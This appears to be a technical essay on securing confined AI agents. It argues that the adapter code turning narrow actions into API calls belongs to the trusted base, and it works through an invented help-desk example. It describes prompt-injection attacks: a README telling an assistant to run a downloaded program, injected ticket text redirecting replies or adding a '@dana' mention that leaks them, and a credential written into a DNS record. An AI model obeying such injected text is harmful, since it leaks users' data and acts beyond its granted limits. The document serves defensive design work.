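# Adapter code as part of the trusted base in confined AI agents

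## Confined agents, narrow actions and the code between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code and manage servers, which requires access to real systems. Agents usually reach such systems through an API, a set of calls that one program can send to another. Each call includes a credential, a secret string such as a token or key that establishes on whose authority the call is made.

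The designers of a confined agent give it a small set of narrow actions instead of the full API. Each is an operation with few arguments and a stated limit on its effects, such as "reply to a ticket in this queue". These actions and the rules for combining them make up the agent's action language. The adapter is ordinary code that receives a narrow action and carries it out by calling the real API with a real credential. This arrangement is meant to provide confinement, which means that whatever the agent tries, it causes no effect and leaks no data outside a stated bound.

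### From model output to executed call

A language model produces output but does not run code itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes every tool call in its developer documentation as a round trip. The developer's application sends the model a user's message and a list of tools. The model returns a structured block that names a tool and its arguments, along with a flag showing that it stopped to use a tool. The application reads the block, runs whatever code it has for that tool, and sends the output back in a result block. The model then continues, perhaps by requesting another tool, and the application repeats the cycle as long as the model's responses include the flag.

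The list of tools includes a schema for each, a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and the values each may take. The example weather tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has one required argument, a location, which must be a string. Such a schema constrains the form of a request and very little else. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a retail case in which an agent asks for a refund while the customer's return still has the status "not shipped". The call can be well formed, but a separate monitor has to stop it because nothing earlier in the run has established that the goods came back.

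The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools to agents, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. A client sends the server a `tools/list` request to learn which tools exist and a `tools/call` request, with the tool's name and arguments, to use one. The current version came out in July, when Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the protocol's main software kits at close to half a billion a month.

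Many MCP servers are adapters around an existing API. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) compared GitHub's published description of its repository search with the search tool in GitHub's official MCP server. The argument names, types and permitted values match almost word for word, and the tool's code passes the request straight to the API. But MCP servers can offer far fewer operations than the APIs behind them. GitHub's API has over 600 operations and its MCP server has 51 tools, while Slack's API has over 200 methods and its server has 8 tools. Leaving out operations narrows the interface, but it doesn't by itself limit what the remaining tools can do.

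Engineers mostly think of adapters as code for connecting components. *Agent Adapter*, a design pattern from CSIRO, the Australian science agency, describes a component that converts an agent's messages into the format a tool expects and passes the results back. It lists interoperability, adaptability and lower development cost as benefits, but not security. For a confined agent, the adapter must also ensure that each call it makes stays within the limit stated for the action it received.

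### Why designers shrink the interface

The quick way to make an agent useful is to give it a shell (a command line on which it can run any program) and an access token with broad permissions. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents routinely get a repository, a shell and network access. The danger is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads steers it as if it were an instruction. This works because web pages, files and emails enter the same context as the user's request, with no reliable mark to tell them apart.

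Dehghantanha (2026) describes a simple case in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents. A user asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. The assistant downloads one and reads its README file, where an attacker has left a line telling AI systems to download and execute a program. The assistant can do this because it has access to a shell. Real attacks have worked in much the same way. Hempel and colleagues cite one in which repository content led a coding assistant to send out private SSH keys, which log a user into other machines. Several of the attacks they cite exploited no software bug and used only permissions the agent legitimately had. Security writers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who has none.

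On AgentDojo, a benchmark that Hempel and colleagues used to test their defence, prompt injections succeeded against undefended agents 47.0% of the time. The rate depends on the model and on how persistent the attacker is, but a rate close to this makes it hard to base a security claim on the model resisting injections. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

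A designer can use an action language to limit what a model can ask for if it is fooled. Rules about narrow actions are also much easier to write. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent to upload a file copied from a sensitive server list, unless the agent has rewritten the file since. If the agent has separate tools for writing, copying and uploading, the rule can refer to each directly. If it has only a shell, every event is a command string, and the rule can only approximate the same intent because there are many ways to copy a file from a command line.

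The idea is older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, found that existing machines could not safely serve users with different clearances if those users could write programs. A query system was feasible on the same machines if it checked every reference to the database and its users could only query. Anderson warned that someone could hide a trap door in the query system itself, so everyone who designed it or maintained the operating system under it had to be cleared and highly reliable.

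An action language protects nothing if the agent has another way out. Hempel and colleagues raise this objection to defences that watch only an agent's declared tools, because a script that the agent writes and runs bypasses them. Their system runs the agent inside a small virtual machine and mediates at its edge, where a tool call, a shell command and a script the agent wrote all turn into the same file and network operations. I think an action language therefore needs isolation underneath it, so that only requests to the adapter can leave. Isolation can't replace the action language, though, because at the edge of a virtual machine a reply to a customer is one more outgoing request, and somebody still has to decide which requests are acceptable.

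### Confinement and the reference monitor

The term confinement goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer running someone else's service program on private data. Known techniques could already keep the program away from the customer's other files. The harder problem was to stop it from sending its owner the data it had properly received. Lampson wanted a solution that would prevent any program from leaking data, though a misbehaving program might get stuck trying to escape.

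Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as a file written into the owner's directory or a message to one of the owner's processes. Less obviously, the service can encode data in its bill, because the owner must receive a copy. It can also vary its ratio of computing to input and output, which another program can detect from the machine's performance. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are not intended for communication at all.

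Lampson proposed a rule he called transitivity, which requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak his data nor help a confined caller leak it. Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would be safest, but Lampson rejected it as impractical. Transitivity matters for adapters because every action an agent takes is a call to an adapter, and an adapter must reach the outside world to be useful.

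Lampson dealt only with leaks. An agent whose actions trigger API calls can also delete a record or pay out money, so confinement here covers every effect. An effect is any change, disclosure or message in the outside world that an API call causes, directly or indirectly. Lampson's legitimate channels, such as the bill, remain a problem. He thought that restricting the bill's form could cut that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but a free-text reply to a customer can leak far more.

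A recent formal treatment is useful for showing where the difficulty ends up. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) models an agent in role *r* as a function α_r. Its inputs are the slice of the system's state *s* that the role may see, written project(*s*, *r*), and an oracle trace ω, which supplies the unpredictable part. Two properties follow:

- If project(*s*₁, *r*) = project(*s*₂, *r*), the agent returns the same answer in both states for the same ω. Nothing outside its slice can influence it.
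- When the agent takes its step, the result is an action *a*, and the state afterwards equals the state before: *s*′ = *s*.

Both proofs follow directly from the definitions. An agent of this kind is harmless by construction, because it only returns a description of an action. Any change to the world happens later, when other code acts on *a*.

What should that other code look like? The classic answer is the reference monitor, which Anderson set out a year before Lampson's note. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that program may do. Anderson placed three requirements on the mechanism that implements it:

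1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The second requirement has an important consequence for adapters. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs are part of the security mechanism, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Anderson's example was the Honeywell HIS 635, a computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that check switched off. The supervisor was therefore part of the security mechanism, and with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

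The trusted base (in full, the trusted computing base) is the modern name for all the components whose failure could break the confinement claim. Authors disagree about what goes in it. Hempel and colleagues include the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine, but exclude the agent and its model as potentially hostile. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and its system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer. His list is broader and covers the components an attacker could compromise to undermine the system's security in general. For a claim that has to hold whatever the agent tries, the model must stay outside the base, because otherwise one successful injection would be enough to break the claim.

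### One reply, followed through

An invented help desk has 12,000 tickets in its system, and a support agent works through a queue of 40 of them. One of the agent's narrow actions is `reply(ticket, text)`. The designers have defined its limit as one comment on one of those 40 tickets, visible only to the person who opened that ticket.

A customer has opened ticket 7316 to ask why a parcel is late. The model reads the ticket and produces a request with the name `reply`, the ticket number 7316 and two sentences of apology. The adapter checks the request against the tool schema, and it passes because the ticket is a number and the text is a string. The adapter then builds the call `POST /tickets/7316/comments`, puts the two sentences in the body and attaches its token, which the model never sees. The help desk's API validates the token, stores the comment and shows it to the customer. The API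 sends a short confirmation back through the adapter to the model, which moves on to the next ticket.

The next ticket contains an injected instruction below the customer's question, telling the assistant to post a certain link on ticket 9020, which belongs to another department's queue. If the model complies, its new request has the same form as the last one but a different ticket number. The request is valid under the schema, and the API accepts it because the organisation issued the adapter a token that is valid for all 12,000 tickets.

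Having a ticket number does not prove that a caller may use it. Model Context Protocol applies the same principle to the identifiers that servers issue to track a shopping cart or a browser session: "a handle is a name, not a capability". A server that can identify its callers should therefore check their authority over the handle on every call. In the help desk, the caller is the adapter, which has authority over everything, so this check would always pass.

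Something has to compare 9020 with the list of 40 tickets after the model produces its output and before the comment is stored. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys mechanisms that examine the proposed call and its arguments, mechanisms that work out which resources an operation will touch, and mechanisms that restrict the requests a tool can send. The help desk as described so far has none of these. Its design document limits the agent to 40 tickets, but the token opens 12,000, and nothing described so far keeps the agent away from the other 11,960.

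## Why the adapter must be trusted

The help desk's designers could deal with ticket 9020 by adding one line to the adapter to compare the requested ticket number with the list of 40. The confinement claim would then depend on that line, on everyone who later edits the file, and on some things that no edit to the adapter can fix.

### The argument for confinement

The claim that an agent is confined is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

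1. The stated limits are the right ones, so nothing harmful can happen while every action stays within its limit.
2. The adapter is sound, meaning that its calls never cause an effect outside the limit stated for the requested action.
3. The API behaves as the adapter's author assumed.
4. The agent has no route to the outside world except through the adapter.

A formula makes premise 2 exact. Let *f* be the adapter, so that *f*(*a*) is the API call (or calls) it makes for action *a*. Let *s* be the state of the outside system at that moment, including which tickets exist, who opened them and which are in the queue. *E*(*f*(*a*), *s*) is the set of effects those calls cause, and *B*(*a*, *s*) is the set of effects the stated limit allows. The adapter is sound if, for every action *a* and every state *s*,

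*E*(*f*(*a*), *s*) ⊆ *B*(*a*, *s*).

For a reply on ticket 7316, *B* allows one comment on that ticket, visible to the customer who opened it. For a reply on ticket 9020, *B* is empty because the ticket isn't in the queue. The original adapter posts a comment there anyway, so *E* has a member that *B* lacks and the adapter is unsound. With the queue check, the adapter makes no call, so *E* is also empty and the formula holds. An adapter that refused every request would also be sound, because soundness doesn't require that customers get answers.

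The formula covers "every action", including requests that no sensible agent would make, because an attacker who has injected an instruction may choose the arguments. A team that tests its adapter only on requests from a well-behaved model has tested very little of what the formula requires.

Premise 3 is necessary because the formula concerns the API's actual effects, which cannot be determined from the adapter's code. The adapter's author predicts those effects, mostly from the API's documentation. If *Ê* stands for the predicted effects, a code review can establish that *Ê*(*f*(*a*), *s*) ⊆ *B*(*a*, *s*). Soundness follows only if *E*(*f*(*a*), *s*) ⊆ *Ê*(*f*(*a*), *s*) also holds, meaning that the API has no effects the author did not expect. Suppose the help desk emails every new comment to everyone copied on the ticket. The adapter passes review because it posts one comment on the right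 ticket, but a third party still receives the text.

Premise 1 can fail even when the adapter works correctly. The limit on `reply` covers where a comment goes and who sees it, but not its content. An injected instruction could lead the model to include the previous customer's home address, and the adapter would post that reply as specified.

Premise 4 fails if the agent has a shell with network access or finds a forgotten token in a configuration file. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer between agents and their models, tools and storage. The paper acknowledges that its entire security argument depends on agents having no other path to these resources, and it leaves the deployer to ensure this.

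Suppose an agent requests actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. By premise 4, its only effects on the world are those of the calls *f*(*a*₁) to *f*(*a*ₙ). By premises 2 and 3, each call's effects stay within the limit for its action, and by premise 1 nothing harmful can happen within those limits. This argument doesn't depend on the model's goals or intelligence, so it holds even if an attacker takes over the model completely. But it fails if there is a mistake in *f*, so the adapter is by definition part of the trusted base.

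### Permission and authority

The help desk agent can have substantial access through the adapter, even though it never sees the token and can only send the adapter requests. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions are the actions it may perform on things it can access directly. Its authority is the effects it can cause, either directly or through other programs it may interact with. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though his permissions haven't changed, so his authority depends on what Alice does.

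The agent is in Bob's position and the adapter is in Alice's. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to calculate an upper bound on authority. An analyst can look only at who may access what and assume that every program does its worst. The agent may call the adapter, so this bound is all 12,000 tickets. The analyst can instead get a tighter bound by taking the behaviour of some programs into account. With the queue check, the bound falls to 40 tickets, and the difference is due entirely to the adapter's code.

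Miller and Shapiro thought that security researchers had relied too much on the first calculation. Formal work over the previous 30 years had implicitly treated all programs as hostile. Researchers had therefore claimed to have proven that capability systems, in which a program can use a thing only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, could not enforce some basic policies, including confinement. But programmers were enforcing those policies in practice by using simple programs to limit the rights of complex, untrusted ones.

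The need to trust the adapter isn't a reason to reject the design, because an adapter is a simple program. A person can read its few hundred lines, so it is much better to trust than a language model. But the tighter bound is only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of what those lines do.

### The original confused deputy

The first program to be called a confused deputy resembled an adapter much more than an agent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler kept in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

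The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered some obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write a user's output anywhere in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody might have to modify the compiler each time a new one appeared. He found it most interesting that the output code had been correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when the staff added the licence, and they could have discovered this only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

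An adapter's soundness depends on its credential as well as its code. If the help desk's token gives access to only the 40 tickets in the queue, an adapter with no queue check is sound, because the API refuses a call on a ticket outside the queue, such as 9020, and the call has no effect. If an administrator replaces the token with a broader one, the adapter becomes unsound even though its code hasn't changed. A reviewer who reads only the code therefore can't establish that the adapter is sound.

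Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. The help desk's adapter can't use this fix because the agent supplies no authority of its own. The adapter makes every call with its own token, and the agent's permissions exist only in a list that the adapter checks.

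Hardy preferred capabilities. The user would hand the compiler a reference that both identified a file and authorised writing to it, instead of a file name. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that have the same result. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the files and passes them to `cat` already open, so `cat` needs no other access.

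An adapter that takes a ticket number and looks it up with a broad token works like `cp`. To make it work like `cat`, the help desk would have to issue 40 references that each open one ticket, and the agent would pass one to the adapter when requesting a reply. Even a badly written adapter then couldn't open ticket 9020. If the help desk can't issue such references, the adapter could keep a table of them itself, but then the designers would have to trust the table.

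### Measuring excess authority

How much damage an unsound adapter can do depends on its credential. Let *P*(*c*) be the set of effects that credential *c* permits. Its excess authority is whatever remains after removing everything that the narrow actions are meant to permit:

*X*(*c*) = *P*(*c*) \ ⋃ *B*(*a*, *s*), with the union taken over all actions *a* and states *s*.

For the help desk, a rough measure is the number of pairs of one ticket and one operation. Suppose the token lets its holder read, comment on, reassign, close and delete any ticket, which makes 5 × 12,000 = 60,000 pairs. The agent is only meant to read and reply to 40 tickets, or 80 pairs. The excess is 59,920 pairs, about 99.9% of what the token permits. The designers could narrow the token by operation, by ticket or both:

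| What the token permits | Pairs permitted | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| All five operations on all tickets | 60,000 | 59,920 |
| Reading and commenting on all tickets | 24,000 | 23,920 |
| All five operations on the 40 tickets in the queue | 200 | 120 |
| Reading and commenting on the 40 tickets in the queue | 80 | 0 |

Limiting the token to the queue removes far more pairs than limiting it to two operations, but the count doesn't measure severity. The 120 excess pairs in the third row include deleting all 40 tickets, which could be worse than many unwanted comments.

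Taking the union over all states can hide excess authority when tickets enter and leave the queue. If any of the 12,000 tickets might be in the queue one day, a reply to each of them is within the limit in some state. By the definition above, a token for reading and commenting on everything would then have no excess authority, even though it gives access to 11,960 tickets that the agent shouldn't touch today. The figures in the table avoid this problem by holding the queue fixed. For a changing queue, the designers should compare *P*(*c*) with the limits in the current state, and the credential has to change whenever the queue does.

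The calculation must also include every credential the adapter's code could reach. Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for software that hosts agents, notes that operations sharing a process also share its memory and credentials. An attacker who compromises any code in the process can therefore reach all of its credentials. For example, a help desk adapter with a narrow token might share a process with a payments adapter whose token can issue refunds. Even if neither adapter had excess authority on its own, a bug that let an attacker run code in the help desk adapter would also expose the refund token. Grida requires a separate compartment when combining authority in this way would violate either side's guarantees.

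### Would a narrow credential be enough?

Given the last row of the table, a reader might object that no one should have to trust the adapter if the token permits exactly what the narrow actions permit.

The objection has a simple proof. The API rejects any call that the token doesn't cover, so *E*(*f*(*a*), *s*) ⊆ *P*(*c*) whatever adapter code *f* is used. If *X*(*c*) is empty, everything in *P*(*c*) is within the limit of some narrow action. A faulty or malicious adapter therefore can't use the token to cause any single effect outside the overall bound.

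This guarantee is valuable, but it holds only if the adapter has no other way to send data out, the API checks the token correctly, and the issuer provides the right token. A malicious adapter with an open internet connection could send customers' messages anywhere without using the token. Dehghantanha puts secret storage and the issuing of credentials in the trusted base, and a design that relies on narrow tokens depends heavily on both.

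Even with those conditions met, the guarantee is weaker than soundness. It ensures only that each effect is within the limit of some action, whereas soundness ensures that it is within the limit of the action the agent requested. Suppose ticket 7318 is also in the queue and a bug makes the adapter post the reply for ticket 7316 on 7318. The token permits comments on both tickets, so the reply is posted and the wrong customer can read about someone else's parcel.

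The difference becomes more serious when actions have different rules. For example, an agent might be free to preview refunds but need a person's approval to issue one, with both actions using the same API call and a flag marking previews. If the adapter omits the flag from a preview, it issues the refund without approval. Narrowing the token's permissions doesn't help, because the adapter must still be able to issue approved refunds.

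A stricter approval procedure doesn't protect against a faulty adapter if it checks only the request. In *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a gate checks tool calls before the agent's software dispatches them. Each approval is tied to a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's name and exact arguments, so a changed recipient needs a new approval. This stops a model from getting approval for one request and making another. But if the adapter makes the wrong API call for an approved request, the hash still matches and the gate doesn't catch the error.

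A narrow credential also doesn't control what the adapter returns to the model, only what the API sends to the adapter. Suppose an action called `check_phone` tells the agent whether the last four digits a customer has given match the number on file. The adapter has to read the whole number to answer yes or no. If it returns the customer's full record instead, the model has data that the designers meant to withhold, and an injected instruction can get the model to put it in a reply.

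Finally, a credential check normally evaluates one call at a time, so it can miss harmful sequences. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe a maintenance task in which an agent reads a value from a local file and puts it in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public directory of names. The value is the server's API credential, though the instructions call it a "deployment check", and whoever controls the domain can read the record. Reading files and updating DNS records are both ordinary parts of the job.

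A sound adapter could also carry out this sequence if its limits describe each action separately. Designers can write better limits by including the run's history in the state *s*. *B* would then be empty for a DNS update whose value came from a secret file. But these limits require code that tracks where values came from, and that code joins the trusted base.

Repetition is a simpler kind of sequence. An adapter that times out while posting a comment may try again even though the first attempt succeeded. The customer then gets the same reply twice, or many times if the adapter keeps retrying, and the token permits each copy. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that records a call's result as unknown if the system crashes after sending the call but before receiving the result. The runtime does not blindly send the call again.

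The objection therefore holds for the outer limit on any single effect. The designers still trust the adapter for everything narrower, including who gets which reply, which actions need approval, and what the model may see.

### What published designs take on trust

Several recent designs for securing agents specify their trusted base, but they differ on whether it includes tool code. *AGATE* and *AGENTKERNEL* use "adapter" for components that connect the security layer to the agent's software. The code that turns a request into an API call instead goes by names such as tool, app or provider.

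*ACE*, a design that Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, goes furthest in distrusting this code. It assumes that an attacker may control an app's code, schema and description. To keep such apps from influencing the plan, a model first writes the plan as a short program, using only the user's query and not the list of installed apps. The program refers to abstract apps, such as one that sends email. A second stage matches each abstract app to an installed one, and each installed app runs in its own container with restricted privileges.

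Before anything runs, the system checks where data would flow. In one example, it rejects a plan that loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data. The check relies on each app's registered clearance without verifying it. It also does not cover what an app does with data it receives, so it would not detect an email app with the right clearance sending an extra copy to its developer.

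The matching stage also assumes that data is translated correctly between apps. An abstract app and an installed one may take their arguments in a different order or return different types of output, so a language model builds a compatibility layer to translate between them. That layer does part of an adapter's work. Li and colleagues check that data has the right type, but this check doesn't catch two swapped arguments of the same type.

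Li and colleagues' experiments measure whether the system runs an attacker's app, and provide little evidence about what an app does once it is running. On one benchmark, injected text did not cause an attacker's app to run in any of 1,054 cases. On another, attackers' apps ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. In each of the three, the app's description suited the user's request (an app for analysing market data, for instance), so Li and colleagues didn't count these as violations. That choice is reasonable in a test of prompt injection. The three cases are more worrying for confinement, because under their threat model the attacker writes the description, and can get the system to choose an app by describing something useful.

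CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, derives its program from the user's query alone. An interpreter runs the program and applies security policies to its tool calls. The policies can stop private data from going into the wrong tool, but they don't verify that the tool's code does what its name suggests.

Zou and colleagues also allow for malicious tools, but try to contain them through the operating system. Before a tool runs, their system works out which file paths, network endpoints and DNS queries it may use. The kernel then enforces this list on the tool and on every process it starts. This would stop a help desk tool from sending data to an attacker's server, but not from posting on ticket 9020 when the agent asked for 7316, because both comments go to the same endpoint. A further layer compares the agent's plan with a record of each tool call's arguments,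 timing and result. But if the tool posts on 9020 and reports success on 7316, the record still matches the plan.

*AGATE* and *Agent libOS* focus on deciding whether a request should go ahead. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues judge a tool call by its recorded arguments and destination, and they note that downstream programs and remote services can have effects the gate never observes. *Agent libOS* allows a request only if the agent's process is live and holds the right capability, the task allows the operation, a policy or a person approves it, the budget covers it, and the request goes through a defined low-level operation. These conditions apply to the request and the process making it, whereas the soundness formula concerns the effects of the call that follows.

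Zhang includes providers, the components that reach outside resources, in the trusted base, but trusts each one only as far as its declared boundary requires. Some providers have a great deal of power. For example, an MCP server started as a local program runs as native code under the host's account. The system keeps detailed records of what it sent and what came back, but Zhang warns that even complete records don't prove that a provider behaved honestly. The design can help reduce the amount of trusted code by placing checks at the operation that touches the resource instead of in a wrapper around it, so agent-written code in between can't skip them.

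Dehghantanha's survey is less clear about whether tool code is trusted. It includes sandboxes, brokers and schema validators in the trusted base and excludes the output of tools and plug-ins, but the code that produces this output is in neither list. The survey does cover the danger, listing overly broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks through APIs and describing a calculator plug-in that secretly misuses the agent's privileges.

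Each of these designs improves on an agent with a shell and a broad token, and a team could combine several of them to control which requests go ahead, which data reaches a tool and which servers the tool can contact. The combination would still not check that the call made for a particular request stays within that request's limit. Zou and colleagues come close to naming this problem in their list of open questions. They ask who writes an agent's capability boundary, which is a question about premise 1, and how to validate a tool's manifest (its declaration of the access it needs) against what the tool's code does.

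## How a narrow action and its API call come to mean different things

A semantic gap is a difference between what a narrow action is defined to do and what the API call behind it does. Some gaps come from programming mistakes. Others come from documented features of the API that the adapter's author didn't know about, or didn't think of as effects. For example, an ordinary feature like the @mention can make the help desk's adapter unsound, even with its queue check.

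### A reply that reaches a third person

The adapter for `reply(ticket, text)` now does this:

```
reply(ticket, text):
    if ticket not in queue: refuse
    POST /tickets/{ticket}/comments
        body = text
        visible_to = requester
```

To a reviewer, the code seems to match the action's stated limit.

Suppose the help desk has a feature meant for its human staff. When a comment contains an @ sign followed by a user's name, the server adds that user to the ticket's copy list and emails them the comment, even if the comment was sent through the API. Real products have similar features. According to Zendesk's *Using mentions*, a staff member whom a colleague mentions in a comment is automatically copied on the ticket and then receives the usual emails for it. GitLab's *External participants* describes a command that staff can type to add an outsider, who then starts receiving notifications.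 Both companies describe people typing into a web interface, so anyone writing an adapter for either product would have to test whether text sent through the API has the same effect.

An attacker with the username `dana` opens ticket 7320, which lands in the queue. Its text tells the assistant to end every reply with "@dana". If the model complies, its next request is a polite answer on ticket 7321 with the mention at the end. The adapter's author predicted one effect:

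*Ê* = {comment on 7321, visible to its requester}.

The API actually causes three:

*E* = {comment on 7321, visible to its requester; Dana added to the copy list; comment emailed to Dana}.

*B* contains only the first, so the adapter is unsound. Every line of its code does what the author intended, but premise 3 (that the API behaves as the author assumed) is false. Dana also stays on the copy list after the agent has finished and receives whatever human staff later write to that customer. A leak like this can happen without an attacker if a customer refers to somebody by username and the model quotes the sentence back.

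The adapter could reject any text containing an @ sign. It would then also reject replies that contain an email address, which makes the agent less useful but doesn't weaken its confinement. More seriously, the filter has to recognise everything the server recognises. If the server decodes the text before looking for mentions, the filter must decode it the same way. The filter will also miss any other text command that the adapter's author doesn't know about. Posting the reply as an internal note and checking the copy list before publishing might not help, because in Zendesk a mention in an internal note also adds the person to that list.

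Turning off mention processing on the server is better than filtering mentions out of the text. Zendesk doesn't support mentions in tickets from Facebook or X, which allow only plain-text comments. If the help desk's API has a plain-text option that turns off mentions and commands, the adapter can set it on every call. Otherwise the designers must choose between an unreliable filter and a wider limit, such as "one comment, which may also notify any user". The wider limit would describe the adapter correctly, but anyone relying on the confinement claim would have to accept that replies can reach strangers.

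### Fields the adapter leaves out

Most API calls have optional fields, and the server fills in the ones a caller omits. An action called `create_repository(name)` might be meant to create a private repository. For *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server and recorded its outgoing requests. A call that supplied only a name produced a request for a public repository, but the next release changed the default to private. When the call set the `private` field explicitly, the repository was private in both versions.

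An adapter can also introduce such a default itself. Kim and Kang found that one release of Microsoft's Azure MCP server always enabled public network access when it created a Redis data store. The caller had no argument for disabling it.

Some defaults give other people powers that they may use later. Under the defaults in Google's *Events*, every guest at a calendar event can see the other guests and invite more. An action defined as scheduling a meeting with three named people can therefore result in a meeting that includes a fourth, whom the adapter never named. Microsoft's equivalent call lets invitees propose a new time unless the caller turns this off.

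The adapter's author should set every field that affects who can see, join or change something, even when the current default is right. A reviewer needs the API's full list of fields as well as the adapter's code, because the dangerous fields are the ones missing from the code.

### Text that another program parses again

An adapter may treat an argument as plain text and pass it to a program that runs it as a command. Anthropic's reference server for the PostgreSQL database offered an action that was supposed to run a query without changing anything. The server opened a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses writes, then ran the agent's text and rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that this failed because the database driver accepted several statements in one string, so the text could close the read-only transaction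 and then delete every table.

The repaired adapter sends the text as a prepared statement, which can contain only one statement, and discards the database connection after each call. Discarding the connection is necessary because calls used to share connections, so a setting changed in one call could carry over to the next. For example, one caller could make other users' queries fail by cutting the query time limit to a millisecond. A database account with fewer privileges would have protected the tables but not prevented this.

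The reference server for Git, the version-control program, had the same kind of flaw. Two of its actions were meant to compare versions of code or switch between them, and they passed the version's name straight to the `git` command line. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), Git treated a value that looked like a flag as an option, and one such option could overwrite a file. The corrected server rejects values that begin with a hyphen and checks that any other value names a real version.

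Adapter authors can't always rely on a library to handle this, because its checks may be incomplete. GitLab (2026) describes a flaw in GitPython, a library for running Git from Python programs. GitPython keeps a list of unsafe options but checked it only for four network operations, and other functions passed the caller's options through unchecked. Adapters can also check some of their own arguments and miss others. Akamai found that an MCP server for the Apache Doris database validated the query but not the database name, which it then added to the front of the query.

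Where possible, an adapter should use an interface that keeps data separate from commands. If none exists, it should convert each argument to something narrower than text, such as a number or an entry from a fixed list. The designers of the action language can also avoid the problem by defining narrower actions. As Datadog Security Labs note, a conventional application would never run arbitrary SQL (the language of database queries) from a user, but developers of agent tools often want something open-ended. An action such as `orders_for(customer)`, with its query already written into the adapter, gives an attacker much less control over what the database runs.

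### Names that resolve to a different object

An adapter can check one object and then act on another. For example, a path may appear to be inside a permitted folder but lead elsewhere once the operating system follows its links. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, observe that a sandbox doesn't help if the code that dispatches tool calls resolves a path outside it. In their account, an agent can be unsafe even when each of its components is correct.

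Sometimes the request doesn't name an object, because the connection determines which object it applies to. Kim and Kang had a model request a list of tasks from OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. The request had no arguments, and the model made it in a session with no tasks. They then forced a reconnection to a different session, and in all three runs the call returned a task from that session. The request and the tool's description stayed the same, so checking either would not have detected the change.

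A credential can also change what a name means. In Google's calendar API, "primary" can replace a calendar's identifier and refers to the main calendar of the logged-in user. When an adapter makes the call, that user is whoever owns the credential. If an adapter with a shared office account receives "add this to my calendar" and passes on "primary", a private appointment goes into the office's calendar.

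The adapter should resolve a name once to a permanent identifier, check that identifier and then use it in the call. With Git, this means passing the identifier of an exact commit instead of a branch name. If the adapter passed the branch name, somebody could move the branch between the check and the call, which security writers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

A permanent identifier ensures that the comment goes to the right ticket, but not that the ticket is still in the queue. A supervisor could move ticket 7316 out of the queue after the adapter's check and before the comment arrives. If the API can make a call conditional on the ticket still being in the queue, the adapter should use that option. Otherwise, there is a short interval in which the reply can reach a ticket outside the queue it is limited to.

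### Effects the caller did not request

When an app creates an event with attendees through Microsoft's API, Microsoft sends invitations to all of them, even if the app's action seems only to record a meeting on a calendar. In the forum post *Save event should have options avoid send out meeting emails to attendees*, a developer named Xu complained that synchronising events had sent emails about old meetings to thousands of customers, though this is a single report. In another thread, *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, developers ask Microsoft for a way to turn the emails off. Without such an option, an adapter could leave the attendee list empty and put the names in the event's description.

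Google Calendar has a notification setting, but Google warns that even when it is set to "none", "some emails might still be sent". *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum* adds that "none" can keep events from reaching external calendars, or lose them altogether for some users. An adapter author who uses it therefore risks breaking the intended effect and still can't guarantee that no emails are sent.

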